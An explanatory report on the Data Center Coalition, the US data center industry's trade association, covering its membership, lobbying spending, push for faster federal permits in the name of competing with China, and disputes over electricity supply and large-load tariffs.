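# The Data Center Coalition in the debates over AI computing power

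## What the Data Center Coalition is and whom it represents

The Data Center Coalition (DCC) is the main trade association of the US data center industry. Founded in 2019 and based in Leesburg, Virginia, it lobbies federal, state and local governments on behalf of companies that own, run or rent data centers. Its members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose data centers train and run much of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence. The DCC's positions on permits, taxes and electricity can therefore affect how fast AI computing power grows.

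### Data centers and the demand for compute

A data center is a building full of servers, with the power and cooling they need. The industry usually measures its size in megawatts, because the power supply limits how many machines can run. Some of the largest belong to hyperscalers, companies that run computing at very large scale for their own products and for cloud customers. The term mainly refers to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A colocation operator, such as Digital Realty, builds data centers and leases space and power in them to others, often including hyperscalers.

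AI has pushed up demand for both kinds of space because frontier models, the most capable at any given time, take an enormous amount of computing power ("compute") to train. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its data well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens, would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. One AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 4,700 years to do this. Fifty thousand chips would need about five weeks and would draw about 75 megawatts throughout, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking. Running the finished model takes far less compute per answer, but the total grows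 with the number of users.

AI developers buy chips by the gigawatt, or thousand megawatts. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of processors from the chipmaker AMD. The hyperscalers' spending is on a similar scale. By late October 2026, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the cloud company Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The count covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 alone at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about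 $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

### Who belongs

Besides the four hyperscalers, the Coalition's members include Oracle, the AI cloud company CoreWeave, and the data center operators Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics*. Josh Levi, the Coalition's president, told Hendrix that it had 15 full-time staff in 2025. Levi also represents the Coalition publicly, and told a House subcommittee that April that the economics of AI, data centers and power consumption were critical to the country's economy and national security (Levi, 2025, *Written Testimony of Josh Levi*).

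The Data Center Coalition's *Membership Opportunities* page sets out six tiers, four of them for owners and operators. Of these four, the Executive, Board and Partner tiers all require at least 150 megawatts of capacity across multiple US markets, for the company's own use or for tenants. That is about twice the power of the hypothetical training run above. The three tiers differ in influence. Executive members lead on priorities and policy direction, Board members have a guaranteed part in governance, and Partners get "ongoing engagement". The General tier is open to smaller companies that have one US facility and have taken tangible steps toward 75 megawatts. A fifth tier is for large end users that own or lease at least 50 megawatts for their own use across two or more US markets. The sixth, for developers whose first buildings should open within two years, is a recent addition; the Data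 Center Coalition's *Join DCC* page listed only five tiers from January 2025.

Members of the Data Center Coalition must have their headquarters in North America, Europe or Japan, which excludes Chinese cloud companies. Firms whose main business is cryptocurrency mining cannot join, and neither can firms that make their money buying and selling land. Suppliers and other businesses connected to the industry can instead join an Industry Advisory Council, which started in January 2025. According to the Coalition's *Industry Advisory Council* page, participants may sit on selected committees and have opportunities to support the Coalition's advocacy. Companies that are primarily utilities cannot join the council either. Apart from the bar on cryptocurrency mining, none of the membership criteria concerns what the servers do, so a company qualifies by its megawatts whether it trains frontier models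 or stores hospital records.

OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore plausibly qualify as large end users, and the Data Center Coalition's *DCC Members* page describes the membership broadly, as "leading data center owners, operators, and end users". But there is no good public evidence that either company has joined. Hendrix does not name them as members, and neither does Cama (2026), in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, who mentions Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Both writers were giving examples, though, so the omission proves little. It is safest to treat their membership as unestablished and not to attribute the Coalition's positions to them.

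### Revenue and lobbying

The Coalition has grown quickly. Its tax filings, in ProPublica's *Data Center Coalition*, show revenue of $525,000 in its first reported year, which ended in June 2020. Revenue rose 85% from 2023 to 2024, from $2,518,247 to $4,671,201. Salaries made up about a third of 2024 spending, and Levi earned $423,663.

The coalition's revenue in 2023 appears to have been roughly double its annual pace in the second half of 2022. Hendrix implies that revenue more than quadrupled by comparing the 2023 figure with $582,558 for "the prior year". But that amount comes from a filing that ends in December 2022 and appears to cover only six months, since ProPublica lists a separate filing for the year to June 2022, with revenue of $706,223. At the pace of those six months, annual revenue would have been about $1.17 million.

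The Coalition's spending on federal lobbying later rose sharply. *Behind the AI boom* (2025), a newsletter from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, reports that the Coalition spent $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025, $125,000 in the second and $360,000 in the third. The law firm Akin Gump began representing the Coalition in Washington that July, which may explain part of the increase. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that the Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, its highest quarterly total to date.

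Axios's claim of a record conflicts with an account of the previous quarter. In *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*, Larreal, Dayak and Lozada put the Coalition's federal lobbying in the last quarter of 2025 at more than $500,000, "including $50,000 specifically on data-center-related lobbying". Federal filings do not divide spending by issue, so the $50,000 may come from an outside firm's separate report. In *Follow the Lobby Money*, an investigation of lobbying disclosures, Shimel (2026) warns that adding a client's filing to its lobbying firm's can count some money twice, because the same activity can appear in both. But subtracting $50,000 still leaves more than $450,000, which is above the supposed record. The published accounts do not show whether the double counting was larger than $50,000 or Axios was wrong about the record.

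The Coalition soon passed the $420,000. Shimel found that its lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 284% higher than a year earlier. OpenSecrets' figure for the year-earlier quarter was $125,000, which would put the 2026 spending at about $480,000.

The Coalition's largest members spend far more on their own lobbying than the Coalition does. In the same quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying and Alphabet spent $5.3 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Those amounts are roughly twelve and eleven times the Coalition's total. In 2025 as a whole, Meta spent $26.29 million and Alphabet $13.10 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The Coalition spent around $1.1 million that year, even using the higher count for the final quarter.

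The ratios overstate the gap in lobbying on data centers, because the Coalition works on little else while the companies also lobby on other issues. Meta also lobbies on privacy, encryption and children's safety online. Google's filing for late 2025 covered $3.4 million of lobbying, and Larreal and colleagues noticed that it mentioned data centers only once, in the phrase "foreign data centers". Google did also lobby on the electricity grid.

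Federal totals also leave out the states, where much of the Coalition's work takes place. VPAP's *Data Center Coalition* shows that the Coalition's Virginia political committee took in $490,100 between June 2024 and March 2025, nearly all of it in six contributions. That is about twice what the Coalition spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. The committee's donations included $50,000 to the leadership fund of the speaker of Virginia's House of Delegates, according to Hendrix. The Coalition also set up a separate group, Virginia Connects, to advertise the industry to Virginians. In Georgia, it urged the governor to veto a bill that would have halted tax incentives for data centers. He did, which suggests that the Coalition influenced him but does not establish that it changed his mind.

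### How far the Coalition speaks for its members

The Coalition and the hyperscalers often appear side by side. In Indiana, for example, Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer and environmental group, negotiated with them over the terms for connecting data centers to the grid. The parties to the settlement that regulators approved in 2025 included a utility, Inskeep's group, the state's consumer advocate, the Data Center Coalition and three of its members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Inskeep told Hendrix that Google and Amazon had each filed testimony independently, with three expert witnesses, and that the Coalition brought its own experts.

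This means that opponents face the same interest several times over and have more witnesses to answer, while the companies need not rely on the association where their own position differs. The Data Center Coalition states in a standard footnote to its written comments that they "do not necessarily reflect the views of each individual DCC member". A Coalition filing is therefore good evidence of what its members could accept as a shared position, but weaker evidence of what a single member, such as Microsoft, would ask for alone.

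Inskeep thought the interests of the industry's members were "sometimes aligned, and sometimes competing". He did not list the divisions, but the membership rules suggest one, because the Coalition admits both landlords and their tenants. All members gain from faster construction and cheaper power. They have less reason to agree on who should bear the loss when a tenant leaves and the operator still owes the utility for capacity it reserved.

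A Coalition position can also matter much more to newcomers than to established companies. In 2025 Ohio's legislature passed a budget provision that would have stopped the state from granting new sales tax exemptions to data center developers. The Coalition lobbied to keep the exemption, and the governor vetoed the provision. Zach Schiller of Policy Matters Ohio, a research institute, pointed out to Hendrix that the provision would not have affected companies such as Amazon, which already had exemptions lasting decades. Amazon may still have cared about the outcome, but a developer looking for its first Ohio site had much more at stake.

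### Newer groups in the same field

The Coalition is one of a growing number of groups lobbying on data centers. Cama found that more than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups reported doing so in the second quarter of 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. They include utilities, manufacturers, unions and environmental groups, many of which have different goals from the Coalition's. Two newer alliances are closer to it in their aims.

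The AI Infrastructure Coalition started in November 2025. Kyrsten Sinema, a former independent senator from Arizona, and Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana, chair it, and a Republican campaign strategist runs it. According to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies*, the group planned to promote President Trump's AI Action Plan and oppose increased scrutiny of the industry. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Digital Realty belong to both this group and the Data Center Coalition. The newer group's members span much more of the supply chain, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the oil company ExxonMobil, and utilities such as Duke Energy, Entergy and PG&E. This broad membership suits a general case for building more, but it makes disputes over electricity rates awkward because a utility and its largest customers may disagree. The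 Data Center Coalition has no utility members, so it is freer to take a position in those disputes.

The American Infrastructure Alliance followed in September 2026, after political support for data centers had weakened. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had previously promoted data centers, had halted approvals for new ones that August, and New York had enacted the first statewide moratorium on building large data centers. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists the alliance's backers as OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, the Blackstone-owned operator QTS, and several building trades unions, including the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers. No hyperscaler is on that list. QTS's co-chief executive, Tag Greason, does link the alliance to the older Data Center Coalition, whose tax filings name Thomas A. "Tag" Greason as its first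 chair.

The alliance offers to help state and local officials write standards and guardrails for data centers in 2027, and in return it hopes to head off moratoriums. Its first campaigns cover Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. Its own polling in Ohio found that 67% of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably, and that opinion reversed when the centers came with pledges on electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. Because the alliance sponsored the poll and attached attractive promises to the question, the result is weak evidence of how voters would treat a real project, but it explains the alliance's strategy. The unions give the alliance a constituency that the Data Center Coalition lacks, though Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* reports some strain within the labor movement over AI.

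The two groups also differ on regulation. The alliance invites rules written specifically for data centers. In late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026), the Data Center Coalition's position was that its members cover their own power costs but that lawmakers should not single them out.

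## The argument from competition with China to faster permits

The Coalition's case for faster permits rests on international competition. Levi set it out in the April 2025 House testimony, a month after the Coalition sent the White House its comments on a planned national strategy for AI. The argument has four steps:

1. Leadership in AI matters to US national security and prosperity.
2. That leadership depends on having enough data centers in the United States.
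3. Shortages of power, equipment and workers, along with inflexible regulation, are slowing construction while global competition grows.
4. The federal government should therefore remove these barriers, partly by speeding up permits.

Levi used stronger language in the Data Center Coalition's *AI Action Plan Press Release*, which announced the March comments. He wrote of enabling "American AI dominance" and of infrastructure "essential to winning the AI race". The comments included more than 30 recommendations, covering power, supply chains and training as well as permits. Levi did not name China in the announcement or in the main text of the testimony, where he referred to "foreign adversaries", but China is the obvious rival, and others who make the same case name it.

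### What the Coalition asked for

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. It applies to a private data center only if the project needs something from a federal agency, such as a permit, money or land. The agency may then have to write either a short assessment or an environmental impact statement, which can take years. A "categorical exclusion" lets the agency skip both for types of project that normally have no significant effect. Levi asked Congress to expand NEPA reform. The Data Center Coalition's *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) recommended a single "programmatic" review of the effects common to most data centers, so that agencies could focus each later review on the individual site.

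The Coalition also asked the government to cut the deadline for suing agencies over energy project permits from six years to five months, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump's AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules*. A shorter deadline could help projects get funding sooner, because lenders may hesitate while a court could still cancel a permit, but it would not speed up the agency's review. It would also give residents much less time to learn of a permit and find a lawyer.

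Hendrix quotes the Coalition's most specific request, which was for a "Nationwide Permit for Data Centers" under the Clean Water Act. Under that law, developers need the Army Corps of Engineers' permission to put soil or other fill into a federally protected stream or wetland. The Corps reviews each project that needs an individual permit, while a nationwide permit approves a whole category of activities in advance, provided they do little harm. Developers often have to notify the Corps first, but they can usually start work if it does not respond within 45 days of a complete notification.

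The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers took an average of 55 days to process a notification and 253 days to process a standard individual permit in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026). The difference of 198 days, or about six and a half months, probably overstates what a typical project would save by filing a notification instead, because projects that need individual permits tend to do more damage and be harder to evaluate.

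### What the government did

On July 23, 2025, the White House released America's AI Action Plan, and President Trump signed an order on data center permits. The plan recommended a NEPA exclusion for data center work that normally has no significant environmental effect, as Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025) explains. Trump's order encouraged agencies to use such exclusions. The order also interpreted NEPA as not applying to federal financial assistance that covers less than half of a project's cost, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Data Centers and Permitting Reform*.

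The Coalition got part of what it wanted on lawsuits. Large projects could now opt into FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal permits and sets a two-year deadline for suing. A data center could qualify with $500 million in committed capital or more than 100 megawatts of new demand. The two-year deadline is still much longer than the five months the Coalition wanted, and only Congress can change the general six-year limit.

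In its furthest-reaching proposal on water permits, the White House recommended that the Army Corps of Engineers explore a nationwide permit for data centers that "does not require a Pre-Construction Notification" and covers an area large enough for a modern AI site, FedScoop reported. The executive order also took up the idea of a dedicated permit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*.

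The Corps did much less. In January 2026 it added data centers, including AI facilities, to the examples in an existing nationwide permit for commercial developments. It kept the notification requirement and the limit of half an acre of water or wetland destroyed. A large site can still qualify if the developer builds around almost all of its wetlands. On a 600-acre site where wetlands cover 1% of the land, filling them all would destroy six acres, twelve times the limit.

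*Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, from the environmental group NRDC, calls the change "a new shortcut for data centers." That seems overstated, since the Corps noted that its list of examples was never exhaustive and data centers are a type of commercial development. Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* describes the changes as modest and notes that the Corps declined larger ones that industry groups had sought. The Coalition may get another chance, because the Corps invited ideas for new nationwide permits until May 15, 2026, according to McNulty's *Army Corps Reissues And Modifies Nationwide Permits, Adding One New Permit* (2026).

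The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Sackett v. EPA* has helped data center developers more than the revised permit has. It sharply reduced the streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects. Willson (2026), in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, describes an analysis of 95 Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. It found that at least 26 data centers had used streamlined permits and dozens more were being built without a wetlands permit. In Milam County, Texas, the developers of a site for OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank withdrew their application after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told its staff to read the ruling more narrowly.

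Federal protection may shrink further. In November 2025 the EPA and the Corps proposed a new definition of protected waters, and took comments on alternative versions until October 9, 2026 (Allen, *EPA, Army propose alternative draft definitions for 'WOTUS'*, 2026). The change could take months off projects near wetlands, though state rules would still apply (Bisnow, *EPA Rule Change Speeds Up Wetland Projects*, 2026).

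Much of the change to NEPA also had other causes. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about what an environmental review must cover, and the administration had weakened its NEPA procedures before it released the plan. It is less clear how much agencies have since used exclusions written for data centers.

### The Coalition's influence

Levi said in the Data Center Coalition's *AI Action Plan Statement* that the Coalition was "pleased to see that many of our policy recommendations were incorporated". He also told Hendrix that the Coalition had consulted directly with the White House science office, which was collecting comments for the plan. This shows that the Coalition had access to the administration and that the administration agreed with it, but not that the Coalition changed the administration's mind.

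Many others wanted similar changes. In *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the data center operator Equinix also said that the plan reflected many of the company's recommendations. Anthropic proposed a programmatic NEPA review for data centers. In the White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025), President Biden's staff had identified lengthy permit approvals as a constraint on AI two months before the Coalition filed its comments.

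The water permit is better evidence of the Coalition's influence, because officials were less likely to think of such a narrow, technical idea on their own. But Meta asked for the same permit, as the WIRED reporter Molly Taft explained in PBS's *The environmental consequences of Big Tech's push to ease regulations*. Meta belongs to the Coalition, so the two may have coordinated, and we can't separate their effects by looking at the order of events.

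It is even harder to credit the Coalition or Meta with the Corps' decision. Nationwide permits expire every five years, and the Corps had proposed the latest renewal on June 18, 2025, before the White House released its plan, as Senator Adam Schiff (2025) noted. The Corps attributed the mention of data centers to "a few commenters", whom it did not name. Most likely, the Coalition and Meta helped put the water permit into the plan, and the Corps then adopted a small part of the idea.

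### Whether faster permits would help the US compete

The argument depends on a link between permits and the AI race, but Levi's figures do not show a strong one. He told Congress that the US had roughly 40% of the world's data center capacity. That estimate comes from a January 2023 McKinsey article and covers all data centers, including those that stream films or store payroll records. A country's share of AI compute depends on how many advanced AI chips it has. The US share is probably well above 40%, because American companies buy so many of these chips and US export rules restrict sales to China.

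China's advantage is in electricity. According to Anthropic, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year, while the US added several dozen. Levi expected demand from US data centers to rise from 25 gigawatts in 2024 to 80 in 2030, an increase of 55. China's new capacity serves its whole economy, and much of it is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. But even a quarter of that capacity, 100 gigawatts, would be nearly twice the increase Levi expected.

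The two countries therefore seem to face different limits. China can power more data centers but has trouble getting the best chips, while US companies can buy the chips but often have to wait for electricity. This gives the Coalition's argument some force, because if China learns to make good enough chips in large numbers, it could install them quickly, and the US would be worse off for having built slowly while it was ahead.

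Competition with China is a better argument for speeding up power plants and transmission lines than for waiving wetlands reviews. Levi called timely access to reliable energy the industry's "greatest challenge", and blamed permit delays for only part of it. The Coalition told the Energy Department that a data center traditionally takes 18 to 24 months to build, while power infrastructure typically takes three to five years. Suppose a developer waits 253 days for a water permit and then builds for 20 months. The building is ready after about 28 months. If power arrives after 36 months, getting the permit 198 days sooner only leaves the building idle for longer. Where power is already available, the developer could open more than six months earlier.

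*America Won't Lose the AI Race for Lack of Ideas* (2026), an opinion article in The Daily Signal, argues that a six-month lead over China "could prove decisive". But a six-month delay at one site does not set the whole country back six months, because AI companies can use other sites in the meantime. The argument is stronger when many projects stall at once.

Salo (2026), who runs an advisory firm, warns in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*, published by the Atlantic Council, that the US could lose to China by failing to build, even if its engineers stay ahead. She cites as evidence the 75 major projects, worth more than $130 billion, whose delay or cancellation in the first three months of 2026 was accompanied by organized local opposition. She imagines a US military in 2030 that is still waiting for computing power while an adversary uses AI to redirect its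 supply chains within hours.

Those numbers make the danger of delay more credible than it was when Levi testified, but they suggest that the cause is local opposition. Faster federal permits do not remove that opposition and could increase it. Near Canton, Ohio, Krista Meredith learned that a data center was coming to her area when construction equipment was already on the site. Willson reports that the only federal permit it needed had been granted the previous August, with no opportunity for public comment. Alys Campaigne of the Southern Environmental Law Center told Inside Climate News that the administration had created "a fake sense of urgency" to roll back protections at the expense of southern communities.

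Amazon, which backs the Canton project, told Willson that it tries to choose sites where it can avoid streams and wetlands. The Corps makes a stronger case for nationwide permits by arguing that quick approval rewards developers who keep the damage small. This is a good defense of the permit the Corps issued, but not of the one the White House wanted, because a permit large enough for a whole AI campus would remove much of the reason to build around the wetlands.

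People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have the more basic objection that racing makes an accident more likely. A developer who thinks a six-month lead is decisive will be reluctant to spend six months testing a model. Chinese developers can reason the same way, so faster construction in the US may lead China to speed up too. The gap would then stay the same, and both countries would have less time to make their systems safe.

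In his testimony, Levi replied briefly that US leadership was vital for "ensuring that AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy". This could be true if US developers are more careful than their rivals and are willing to use some of their lead to delay a model that fails its tests. Levi proposed nothing that would commit them to this, and a faster permit adds computing power whether they are careful or not.

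### The argument in state politics

The Coalition has also made the security argument to voters through its Virginia Connects group, which sent residents text messages and mailers in 2024, while legislators were considering bills that could have hurt the industry. The group called Virginia's data centers "essential to our national security and economic competitiveness" in an online video that showed fighter jets, the Pentagon, the Kremlin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to Hendrix. Two other videos had 5.7 million and 4.2 million views, although the group's YouTube account had fewer than 200 subscribers. A public affairs agency in Richmond promoted the videos, so the view counts probably reflect advertising more than public enthusiasm.

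The security argument is weaker when made to a state than to Congress. If a Virginia county rejects a data center, the developer will probably look in another county or state before it considers leaving the country. Levi told Congress that companies were building in at least 23 states. The county would bear most of the noise and lose the land, while the whole country would share any gain in security. The argument is stronger if many states refuse at the same time, as Salo fears.

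By mid-2026 other groups were citing China to attack opposition to data centers. Chuck Flint of the Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity, a separate organization that opposes data center regulation, asked the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate foreign efforts to slow construction, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Salo also says that China, Russia and Iran are stirring up opposition, but she accepts that residents' worries about electricity bills, water and noise are legitimate. Foreign accounts could amplify worries that residents already have.

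## Electricity as a limit on AI, and who pays for it

Two formulas connect a site's power supply to the amount of AI training it can do:

- Number of chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including cooling and other equipment
- Training compute = number of chips × rated operations per second × utilization × seconds

Suppose a company fills a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks. Each rack holds 72 AI chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.67 kilowatts per chip. If cooling and other equipment add 20%, each chip requires 2 kilowatts, so the site can run 500,000 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization, meaning the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed in practice, the site performs 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 3.9 × 10²⁷ in 90 days. That is 65 times the number of operations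 needed for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model.

The chips assumed for that model performed about half as many operations per watt. So a company that can't get more power can still gain compute by replacing its older chips.

### The wait for power

Levi also called access to power "the pacing challenge for the industry". Transmission lines take longest, at seven to ten years by the Data Center Coalition's figures. A data center built in two years could therefore wait another five to eight for a line that the developer requested at the start. Some sites avoid the wait because the local grid has spare capacity.

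In central Ohio, the local utility, AEP Ohio, stopped signing agreements with new data centers in March 2023, and state regulators did not order it to resume until July 2025. Companies had asked about connecting more than 30,000 megawatts at over 90 sites, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*. The utility expected about 5,000 megawatts of data center demand by 2030, so many of the requests were probably speculative.

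Virginia's problem is more clearly one of construction. The state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that demand for power would double within ten years if nothing constrained it. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) found that meeting even half of the unconstrained demand would require building a large gas plant every two years for 15 years, assuming the state ignores its clean energy law.

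The extent to which electricity limits frontier training is less clear. *How much power will frontier AI training demand in 2030?* (2025), by You and Owen of the research group Epoch AI, projected that the largest training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Few places could supply that through a single grid connection. But the International Energy Agency also named chip packaging and memory as limits on data center growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

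Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips. *Comparing Large Load Tariffs for Data Centers Across U.S. Utilities* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, puts the cost for a 25-megawatt data center at about 6.4 to 9.4 cents per kilowatt-hour under five sets of rates. At those prices, electricity to run the one-gigawatt site for a year would cost about $560 million to $820 million, while the chips would cost $15 billion if each were $30,000. The developer could therefore afford to pay well above the usual rate to get power a year sooner.

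Many developers generate power on site, often with gas turbines. They avoid the wait for a transmission line but still need a turbine, a fuel supply and usually an air permit. Turbines have also become more expensive, according to Beer, Chan and colleagues at E3, whose *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) the Coalition funded.

Data centers can also use less power when the grid is under strain, so that the utility can connect them before it has built enough capacity for peak demand. A training site that paused for 100 hours a year would lose only about 1.1% of its compute. The Data Center Coalition supports voluntary programs of this kind but warns that data centers need to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. That objection is a good one for a hospital's cloud service but much weaker for training, since a developer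 can save a model's progress and resume later. Texas now requires new loads above 75 megawatts to have equipment that allows them to be disconnected remotely in an emergency.

Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Each site processes part of the data, then exchanges updates with the others. For a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, a full set of two-terabyte updates takes 1.6 seconds to send at ten terabits a second. The one-gigawatt cluster could process more than 100 million tokens in that time, so developers would need faster links, compressed updates or less frequent exchanges. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Sevilla and Troynikov, 2025) nevertheless judged a 10-gigawatt run across about two dozen sites feasible.

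Electricity therefore seems more likely to delay frontier training and raise its cost than to stop it. Smaller developers probably suffer most, because they have less money for turbines and fewer sites to choose from.

### The dispute over minimum bills

A utility that builds lines and power plants for a data center usually recovers the cost over decades. If the data center closes early or uses less power than it reserved, other customers may have to pay the rest. Utilities have responded with special rates, called large-load tariffs, that make big customers pay a minimum bill and commit for years. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 new tariffs from 2018 to 2026, 30 of them in the last two years.

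The Coalition told the Energy Department in May 2025 which terms it preferred. Two months later, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio that the Coalition had opposed.

| Term | Data Center Coalition's preference | AEP Ohio tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All very large customers above a set size | New data centers above 25 megawatts |
| Minimum charge | 70–80% of reserved demand, or more if the customer chooses a longer contract | 85% of reserved demand |
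| Contract | 8–12 years, with an option to leave early | Up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up |
| Ramp-up | Often up to four years | Four years |
| Collateral | None for customers with good credit ratings | Required of customers that cannot show enough financial strength |

At an illustrative demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, a data center that reserved 100 megawatts but used only 60 after its ramp-up would pay $600,000 a month if there were no minimum. It would pay $700,000 to $800,000 on the Coalition's terms and $850,000 under the Ohio tariff. If the utility needed the full $1 million for the 100 megawatts to cover its costs, other customers could have to cover $200,000 to $300,000 a month on the Coalition's terms, or $150,000 under Ohio's. If the data center used 90 megawatts, it would pay $900,000 under either.

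Over the eight years after the ramp-up, the difference between the two minimums is $4.8 million to $14.4 million. That is small compared with the cost of a 100-megawatt AI data center, and Ohio's contract length falls within the Coalition's own range. The Coalition also objected that the tariff would impose cumbersome rules on power generated on site, Utility Dive reported, and its energy policy director, Lucas Fykes, told Power Magazine that "no one customer type or industry should be singled out".

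The Coalition had signed a rival settlement with Microsoft, Amazon, Google, a Meta subsidiary and others, according to PUCO (2025), the Ohio commission. It would have covered large electricity users in any industry. A good argument for this is that a factory can also leave a utility with unused lines. Beer and colleagues point to Intel's delayed chip plant, which is also in AEP Ohio's territory.

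The commission replied that data centers carry "industry-wide risks that are not present with other types of customers", as quoted by EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute. If demand for AI falls, many data centers could cut back at once, whereas one steel mill's closure is little evidence that other factories will close. This justifies asking more of data centers, but not exempting a 200-megawatt factory from any comparable minimum. The commission later rejected challenges to the tariff, according to News From The States. In 2026 it approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers in addition to the tariff, WYSU (2026) reported.

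The settlement the Coalition joined in Indiana suggests that the group cares more about neutral treatment than about the exact percentage. It set an 80% minimum and 12-year contracts after a ramp-up of up to five years. Those commitments could last longer than Ohio's, but they applied to any new customer of at least 70 megawatts.

Levi told Congress that the collateral utilities demand ties up capital that companies could spend on more data centers. He asked the federal government to explore ways to give utilities "certainty" when they build. Depending on its design, such a measure could move some of the risk from data center companies to taxpayers.

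### Whether data centers pay their full cost

The Coalition says its members are committed to paying their "full cost of service". Regulators calculate this by adding up a utility's costs, sorting them by cause, such as total energy use or demand at the busiest hour, and dividing them among classes of customers. A class that pays its full share under this method can still raise other customers' bills.

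Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year to supply 1,000 gigawatt-hours, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. New data centers need another 200 gigawatt-hours, which cost $30 million to supply, so the average rises to 10.8 cents. If everyone pays that rate, the data centers pay $21.7 million, and the other customers pay $8.3 million more than before. If the extra supply had cost only $10 million, the average would have fallen to 9.2 cents and the other customers would have saved $8.3 million. Whether data centers pay their "full cost" therefore depends on whether the term means an average share of the whole system's cost or the cost of what the utility adds for them.

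For Virginia's audit, JLARC commissioned a study from E3, which found that current rates divided costs appropriately and that data centers were paying their share. Levi cited this finding to Congress four months later. He did not mention the audit's forecast that data center growth would probably raise costs for all customers, because utilities would have to build so much infrastructure and energy would become scarcer. By 2040, a typical household served by Dominion Energy could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month, before inflation.

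The two findings are compatible because one describes present rates and the other future growth, but only the first supports the Coalition's case. To protect other customers, JLARC suggested creating a separate customer class for data centers, changing how utilities divide costs and updating rates more often. The separate class is hard to reconcile with the Coalition's opposition to singling out the industry.

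In May 2026 the Coalition released the E3 review by Beer and colleagues, which covers 11 studies. The Coalition reviewed the paper before publication, though E3 says the conclusions are its own. The Coalition planned to take the results to Congress and to regulators at every level, according to Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026). Axios lists OpenAI among the Coalition's members, so OpenAI had probably joined by then.

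Beer and colleagues found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. Some evidence suggests that data centers can help other customers. In a study funded by Amazon, the company's data centers each paid an average of $3.4 million more than they cost to serve. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average prices generally fell in the states where demand grew most. This is weak evidence that the growth lowered prices, because developers may choose states where power is already cheap and plentiful.

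The Data Center Coalition's announcement, *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026), went further than the review, because its headline concerns rising costs rather than subsidies. Yet the review discusses a Georgia Tech working paper that estimated a 3.6% rise in residential rates after data centers arrived in some counties. That result is tentative, because the typical data center in the study used only 10 megawatts and companies may have chosen to build in places that were already growing. But it is evidence of higher costs, and Beer and colleagues themselves call the risk of rising rates and cost shifting "real".

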